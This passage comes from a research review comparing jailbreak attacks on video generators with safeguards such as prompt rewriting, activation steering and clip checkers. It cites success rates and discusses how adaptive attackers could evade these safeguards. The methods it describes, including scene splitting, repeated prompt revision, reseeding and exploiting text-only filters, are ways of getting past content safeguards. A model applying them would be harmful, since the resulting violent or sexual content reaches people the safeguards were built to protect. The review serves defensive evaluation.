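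The one exception was when a clip had to pass the checker on all 97 frames. The search then succeeded on 20 requests, compared with 9 for scene splitting (p = 0.035) and 13 for plain prompts. With so many comparisons, one result like this can easily be due to chance, and it doesn't show that the search beats plain prompts.

The search's lead over plain prompts could be chance, but that doesn't prove the strategies are equal. The lead was 7.3 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 0.9 points worse to 15.5 points better. At the top of that range, the search would more than double the 13.8% for plain prompts. If the true lead is about what the team measured, a study would need around 320 requests for an 80% chance of detecting it. This one had 123, of which only the 52 sequential actions produced many successes. Cao and colleagues say the sample can't settle the question.

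### What this means for the gains on commercial services

Peng et al. and SceneSplit report far larger gains over plain prompts, including on violence. The comparison on new random seeds doesn't refute these results, because it used a different task.

The biggest difference between the experiment and a commercial service is the prompt filter. The experiment's list of forbidden words blocked only 4% of plain prompts and 1.6% of the search's prompts, so disguising a request had almost no benefit. Careful wording helps much more on a commercial service that refuses many plain requests. This argument is stronger for pornography than for violence, because results on seven video systems showed that plain requests for violence mostly get through.

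The two kinds of study also define success in nearly opposite ways. Chen and colleagues count a clip as unsafe if any sampled frame is unsafe. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, the checker blocks a clip if it flags a sampled frame as unsafe, so the attempt fails. Making injuries more visible would raise an attack's score under the first rule but could lower it under the second. The requests in Cao and colleagues' experiment also weren't specifically for violence.

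Both teams tested scene splitting on LTX-Video, so it offers the closest thing to a direct comparison. In the original study, splitting raised the success rate for violence from 30% to 80%, but it had up to 15 tries and repeated revisions, while plain prompts apparently had one try. On new random seeds, with four tries each and no revisions, splitting raised the success rate for sequential actions from 32.7% to 38.5%. The number of tries and the revisions probably explain much of the difference between these gains, though the different requests and judges may also contribute. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the original gain, because revising the scenes worked much better on Veo 2 than generating new splits.

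Any of these teams could find out whether its own attack's results survive a new seed by resubmitting the finished prompts and counting only the new clips. If a service doesn't let users choose the random seed, resubmitting a prompt normally draws a new one. Retesting 50 violence prompts with four new clips each, at 60 cents a clip, would cost $120, and the same test of plain prompts would cost another $120.

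## Which safeguards reduce violent output, and what do they cost?

Rewriting the prompt before it reaches the generator has produced the largest measured drop in violence. In a test on six commercial services, it cut the success rate of violence prompts from 56–94% to 16–28%. Steering a model's internal calculations during generation also reduces violence, but by less, and it requires full access to the model. Checks on the finished clip have had mixed results.

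Most of these figures come from the teams that built the defences. None reports an attack designed to beat its own rewriting or steering method, and none measured how often the method ruins an acceptable film fight, news scene or historical battle.

### Predicting where a prompt will lead

A request for two men arguing heatedly in a parking lot contains no words that a blocklist would catch, but a generator may well turn the argument into a fight. *TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that tries to predict this from the text alone, by having a language model work through three steps before the service generates anything.

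The language model first separates what stays the same (the people, the place, the visual style) from what happens. It describes the action as a beginning, middle and end, and fills in any stage the user left out. It also records what the user seems to want, such as a tense confrontation.

In the second step, the language model gives each stage three risk scores between 0 and 1. One rates the stage by itself, another rates the change from the previous stage, and the third rates where the action would end if it continued. The highest of the three becomes the stage's score:

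r_k = max(content risk, transition risk, prospective risk)

With invented scores and a threshold of 0.5, the argument might look like this:

| Stage | Content | Transition | Prospective | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The men argue | 0.1 | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One grabs the other's collar | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| They exchange punches | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The second stage is the first to exceed the threshold, so rewriting starts there. The language model keeps the people, the setting and the opening argument, and replaces the rest with something similar but harmless, such as a verbal standoff. If no stage exceeds the threshold, the prompt goes to the generator unchanged.

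Zou and colleagues tested 50 plain prompts from *T2VSafetyBench* in each of its 14 categories, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Service | Violence: no defence | Violence: TrajShield | All categories: no defence | All categories: TrajShield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixverse 5.5 | 94% | 26% | 70.0% | 15.6% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 80% | 22% | 68.9% | 18.1% |
| Kling 2.1 | 56% | 22% | 51.4% | 17.6% |
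| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 86% | 28% | 69.9% | 18.3% |
| Veo 3.1 | 88% | 24% | 70.3% | 16.0% |
| Sora 2 | 92% | 16% | 90.7% | 20.9% |

Gore fell from 82–100% to 14–32%. On average across the six services, 23% of violence prompts still worked. A user who tried each prompt five times could succeed with up to 73% of them, if the tries were independent.

The rates without a defence are much higher than other teams have found. On Sora 2, Peng and colleagues measured 34% for violence with prompts from the same benchmark, compared with 92% here, and 2% for public figures, also compared with 92% here. Different prompts and changes to the service could explain part of the difference, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 90 points. GPT-4o flagging too many videos doesn't seem to be the reason either, because three human annotators, by majority vote, put Sora 2's overall rate at 91.6%. If Sora 2's true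 rate for violence without a defence was closer to a third, TrajShield's 16% would mean that it cut the rate roughly in half.

Simpler defences did worse in the same test. Across all categories on Sora 2, a list of forbidden words left the attack success rate at 82%, and Toxic-BERT, a classifier for abusive text, left it at 68%. A language model that sanitised prompts without the three steps lowered it to 52%. Ordinary rewriting therefore accounts for more than half of TrajShield's gain on Sora 2, and the step-by-step prediction accounts for most of the rest.

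When Zou and colleagues removed the rewriting step on Kling, the attack success rate for violence rose from 22% to 68%. This is hard to explain, because the rate was 56% with no defence. For sequential actions, it rose to 64%, compared with 28% with no defence. Perhaps the first two steps spell out violent stages that the user's prompt only implied, and the generator then follows the fuller description. However, it is unclear from the paper which text the generator received in this version.

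Results also depend on the language model that does the reasoning. On Kling, 10% of violence prompts and 38% of gore prompts still worked with GPT-4o, compared with 22% and 16% with Kimi K2. A provider would therefore have to test its chosen model on each category separately. It would also have to pay to run the language model on every prompt, including harmless ones, and the main paper doesn't report the running time or price.

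The team also tried 50 real-world unsafe prompts from a video collection that *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) assembled to train a checker of finished clips. Without a defence, between 20% and 48% of these prompts succeeded, depending on the service. With TrajShield, the success rate was below 6% on every service and zero on Veo and Sora. Zero successes in 50 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The prompts cover several kinds of harm, so the result isn't specific to violence.

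### Rewriting with examples, then checking the clip

*T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier defence published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2026, rewrites the prompt and also inspects the resulting video. It uses LLaVA, an open vision-language model, to explain what the prompt means and what its author seems to intend. LLaVA then lists the risky elements, rewrites the prompt without them and checks its own work.

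Abstract instructions to be safe weren't enough for LLaVA, so it receives examples. For each prompt, a program searches 717 harmful video descriptions for similar ones and finds the closest match to each among 143 harmless descriptions. These pairs illustrate the boundary between harmful and harmless content.

T2VShield examines each generated clip as a whole, in segments of about 15 frames, and in segments of about five. An image classifier checks the frames of each segment, and a second classifier checks a caption written by another model. If either classifier detects a violation in any segment, the service withholds the clip.

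The main test used 280 prompts from *T2VSafetyBench*, 20 per category, with GPT-4o and people as judges. These are the GPT-4o figures for all categories together:

| System | No defence | T2VShield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-Sora | 52.9% | 17.2% |
| CogVideoX | 55.6% | 22.4% |
| Pika | 31.3% | 14.7% |
| Luma | 28.7% | 14.2% |
| Kling | 75.5% | 9.1% |

With the defence on, the human figures are similar, at 19.6% on Open-Sora and 11.3% on Kling. Liang and colleagues show violence separately only in a chart for two open models, and a rate based on 20 prompts would be imprecise anyway.

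Kling's starting rate of 75.5% again looks strange. T2VShield's two lead authors also worked on T2V-OptJail, where prompts from the same benchmark succeeded on Kling only 26.7% of the time. The service may have changed between the tests, but the drop to 9.1% isn't reliable evidence of a typical reduction.

The examples seem to matter most. In a test that added the parts one at a time, attacks succeeded 51.1% of the time with simple rewriting by LLaVA. The rate fell to 44.7% with step-by-step reasoning, 29.7% with the examples, and 22.4% with the output check. The complete defence took 17 seconds per clip on one high-end graphics processor. That is tolerable when a clip takes minutes to generate, but far too slow for live video, for which Runway reports review times under half a second.

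Liang and colleagues also used 50 real-world prompts from the SafeWatch collection. On CogVideoX, T2VShield cut the success rate of these prompts from 47.8% to 12.3%, but a list of forbidden words alone cut it to 25.4%. On the benchmark's prompts, the same kind of list only cut the rate from 55.6% to 44.1%. The harmful content is apparently described more openly in the SafeWatch prompts, which makes them easier to stop and may partly explain TrajShield's near-perfect score on such prompts.

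### Filtering and steering inside the model

SAFREE, a defence from 2024, lets the user's words through but changes the numbers that the text encoder makes from them. If a direction in that space of numbers corresponds to a forbidden concept, a program can subtract the part of a word's representation that points that way. In simplified form, with e for the word's numbers and v for a direction of length 1:

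e′ = e − (e · v) v

The new representation e′ has no component along v, so the generator receives the rest of the meaning without the forbidden part. SAFREE also filters the noisy, compressed video during generation. It needs no extra training, but it requires access to the text encoder and the denoising process, which Liang and colleagues say made it difficult to apply to Open-Sora.

Independent tests of SAFREE on video have produced conflicting results. Liang and colleagues found practically no effect on CogVideoX, where attack success rates were 55.3% with SAFREE and 55.6% without. They also list nine minutes of computing per clip, which may include generating the video. Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026, *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*) found that SAFREE reduced gore on Wan 2.1 from 42.0% to 27.5% but barely changed violence on HunyuanVideo-1.5.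 Both teams were promoting a rival method, so neither had much reason to tune SAFREE carefully.

Hong and colleagues use a rival method called activation steering, which adds a correction during generation to the network's activations, the long lists of numbers that carry information from layer to layer. To find the correction, they ran 20 pairs of prompts that differ mainly in one feature. For the colour red, one prompt describes a red vase and the other the same vase without the colour. The average difference between their activations gives a direction for "red", and pushing a night-time street scene in that direction turned it steadily redder. For safety, each pair consists of a violent scene and a harmless one, and the correction pushes towards the harmless one.

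Adding the same correction everywhere can wreck the picture. The team's controller instead measures, at every layer and every denoising step, how far the clip has already moved in the desired direction:

correction = (target − v · z) × K v

Here z is a compressed version of the activations, v is the harmless direction and K is a table of weights calculated in advance. If the target were 8, a reading of 3 would lead to a correction proportional to 5, and a reading of 8 would lead to none. K is calculated to limit both the distance from the target and the size of the corrections, taking into account how a change in one layer affects later ones.

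The compression is necessary because one set of activations in Wan 2.1 contains about 88 million numbers. A table of how each number affects every other would fill more than 30 million gigabytes. The team therefore tracks only the 64 directions along which the activations differ most between the paired prompts.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the share of prompts that produced the forbidden content was:

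| Model and category | No defence | SAFREE | Activation steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5, violence | 32.0% | 30.7% | 22.2% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5, sexual content | 43.8% | 45.5% | 0.0% |
| Wan 2.1, gore | 42.0% | 27.5% | 14.0% |
| Wan 2.1, pornography | 50.0% | 36.5% | 9.5% |
| Wan 2.1, sequential actions | 10.9% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

Steering cut gore by two thirds but violence by less than a third. The percentages for violence suggest that about 150 prompts were tested. Treating the two sets of clips as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about zero to 20 percentage points for the reduction in violence. The drop for sequential actions was two clips out of 55. All the clips used the same random seed, so it is unknown how much the rates would vary with a different seed.

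Violence may be harder to steer away from because it takes so many forms. Nudity looks much the same from clip to clip, but 20 pairs of prompts can hardly cover shootings, stranglings and brawls. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a concept if the pairs don't represent it well, though they don't use this to explain the result on violence.

Video quality held up on the measures used. For violence prompts, the consistency of the main subject's appearance rose from 0.942 to 0.971 with steering. Clips with little movement also score well on that measure, but the share of violence clips with large movements stayed at about 95%. For animal abuse, that share fell from 96% to 59%, which suggests that steering prevented some of the abuse by making the scene nearly still.

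Steering also changed the content more than SAFREE did. GPT-4o described each steered clip and its unsteered counterpart, and a second program scored how similar the descriptions were. For gore, the similarity was 0.41 with steering and 0.69 with SAFREE. Hong and colleagues attribute this to steering removing more harm, which is plausible. But they tested the safety steering only on harmful prompts, so the paper doesn't show how much it would change an ordinary scene.

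Retraining can remove nearly all harmful output, but its drawbacks are much greater. Liang and colleagues trained CogVideoX to answer unsafe prompts with a warning screen, and separately trained it to forget harmful content. Attack success rates fell to 0.0% and 0.1%, respectively. Each method took about 12 hours of training and made the model worse at harmless requests. The score for how well its clips matched those requests fell from 0.299 to 0.145 in one case and 0.157 in the other. The unsafe training prompts came mostly from the benchmark used for the test, which may have made the results look better. On Open-Sora, the same two kinds of training left attack success rates of 34% and 45%.

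A company can apply any of these methods to its own model, but not to one it accesses through a paid service. With open-weight models, the safeguard depends on the user's cooperation, because someone who runs Wan at home can leave out SAFREE or the steering controller and get the original behaviour back.

### Reading the finished clip

SafeWatch is a vision-language model that checks finished videos against written rules. A small network first divides the video into events, and the system takes one frame from each. The main model takes these frames and the rules as input, identifies which rules the video breaks, and explains why. It processes each rule separately because such models tend to weight rules differently depending on their place in a long list.

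Much of the computation in such a checker goes to processing frames. InternVL2, which Chen and colleagues use as an example, turns each frame into 256 units of input, so eight frames make 2,048 units and all 97 frames of a four-second clip make nearly 25,000. SafeWatch keeps only the units that seem most relevant to each rule.

Chen and colleagues report that SafeWatch beat the best earlier checkers by 28.2% on the team's own collection of over two million real and generated videos, while costing about 10% less to run. Its lead on existing test sets was 13.6%. These performance figures combine six categories of harm, so they don't show what share of violent videos SafeWatch catches. Several AI models labeled the team's collection by discussing each video until they agreed, so some of the measured accuracy may reflect agreement with other models rather than with people.

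Taking one frame per event also limits what SafeWatch can detect. In a long video with many scenes, the frames can show how the story develops. But if the first network treats a five-second shove on a jetty as a single event, the main model receives only one frame of it and can't distinguish an assault from a rescue. The order-aware detector in the earlier frame-order study received eight frames of every clip, so it could potentially make that distinction.

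Liang and colleagues tested three other output checks on CogVideoX, where 55.6% of prompts succeeded without a defence.

| Output check | Success rate with the check | Computing time per clip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifier on ten frames | 54.9% | 3.3 s |
| Classifier that reads a caption of the clip | 53.9% | 4.3 s |
| GPT-4o on one frame per second | 47.2% | 5.2 s |

The first two safeguards barely helped. The third result is odd because GPT-4o was both the safeguard and the judge. As a safeguard, it blocked any clip that it scored at 60% or more for harm. Since the filter and the judge used the same model and were given the same frames, the filter should have stopped nearly everything the judge counted as a success, but it stopped only about 15%. GPT-4o may have scored the same clip quite differently each time, or the two procedures may have differed in some unreported way. Either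 way, the table is weak evidence that output checks in general don't work. OpenAI's own checks caught about 95% of the violent and gory clips in its test of Sora 2.

### Attackers who know about the defence

TrajShield did well against existing attacks. When Zou and colleagues tested it against SceneSplit, SPARK, DACA and Ring-A-Bell, the attacks' average success rates across the 14 categories stayed between about 6% and 21%. Zonghao Ying, SPARK's first author, also co-wrote the TrajShield paper, so the team knew at least one of these attacks well.

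But those attacks were designed for services without TrajShield. An attacker who knew about it would look for prompts whose outcome the language model predicts wrongly and the generator still renders as violence. A search that revises its prompts after each clip, as SceneSplit does, might find some if it ran against the defended service. The TrajShield paper doesn't specify whether the attacks could adjust to the defence or whether the team only passed finished attack prompts through it. TrajShield also reads only text, so it could miss harm that comes from an uploaded first frame. In the SafeGen-Bench test, guardrails that checked only the text or only the image failed about 80% of the time in most categories.

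Liang and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know how the filters work but can revise prompts after seeing the results. But their experiments use a fixed set of benchmark prompts, so they don't test even this attacker. Hong and colleagues also report no attacks on their steering method, and they warn that its approximations may not hold for prompts chosen to defeat it. They recommend combining it with a prompt filter or an output check.

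There is good reason to want such tests, since the frame-order team's own adaptive search reduced its order-aware detector to little better than guessing.

### What happens to legitimate violence

Both teams that tested rewriting defences checked that their defence does not affect harmless requests. Each team generated clips from 300 descriptions of everyday activities in MSVD, a collection of short captioned videos, and measured how well the clips matched the descriptions. The scores are comparable only within a row.

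| Defence and system | Match without defence | Match with defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TrajShield on Pixverse | 0.719 | 0.717 |
| TrajShield on Veo 3.1 | 0.717 | 0.701 |
| TrajShield on Sora 2 | 0.715 | 0.716 |
| T2VShield on Open-Sora | 0.158 | 0.163 |

The averages hardly moved, except for a small drop on Veo. But a few badly distorted clips can leave an average almost unchanged. If 5% of prompts each lost 0.2 points, the average would fall by only 0.01. Neither paper reports how many harmless prompts the defence rewrote, or how many harmless clips T2VShield withheld.

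T2VShield's output check tests each clip in many pieces and withholds the clip if any piece is flagged, which raises the risk of blocking harmless clips. Even without overlap, a 97-frame clip yields 28 pieces (the whole clip, seven segments of about 15 frames and 20 of about five). If each piece had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the check could block up to about 25% of harmless clips. Establishing the true figure would require counting the clips it blocks.

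Everyday activities are also the easy case. Sword fights, war films, news reconstructions of crimes, and documentaries about massacres are harder. Neither team tested any of these as legitimate requests.

The violence results may count some over-blocking as success. *T2VSafetyBench* classes a staged fist fight as violence, so when TrajShield turns one into a verbal standoff, the test records a success for the defence. Runway now accepts sword fights and gunfights, and a filmmaker who requested one there would consider the same kind of change a failure. Some of the drop in violence from 83% to 23%, averaged over the six services, could therefore come from changing scenes that some providers allow. The published rates don't show how much.

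OpenAI comes closest to measuring the problem. It reports a 3% false-alarm rate for violence and gore on Sora 2, but doesn't say how many of the harmless clips in that test showed acceptable violence.

Researchers could measure the effect directly by collecting fight, battle and news prompts that a provider's rules permit and generating videos from each with and without the defence. Viewers would then judge whether each video shows the requested scene. SafeWatch could extend this test because it takes the rules as text input, so a provider could add an exception for staged fights and see whether SafeWatch's verdicts change.

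Rewriting a prompt can also mislead the user in a way that a refusal doesn't. A user whose request is refused knows what happened and can appeal or go elsewhere. A director who asks for a duel and gets a video of an argument may instead conclude that the model is bad at duels, and pay for several more attempts before giving up.
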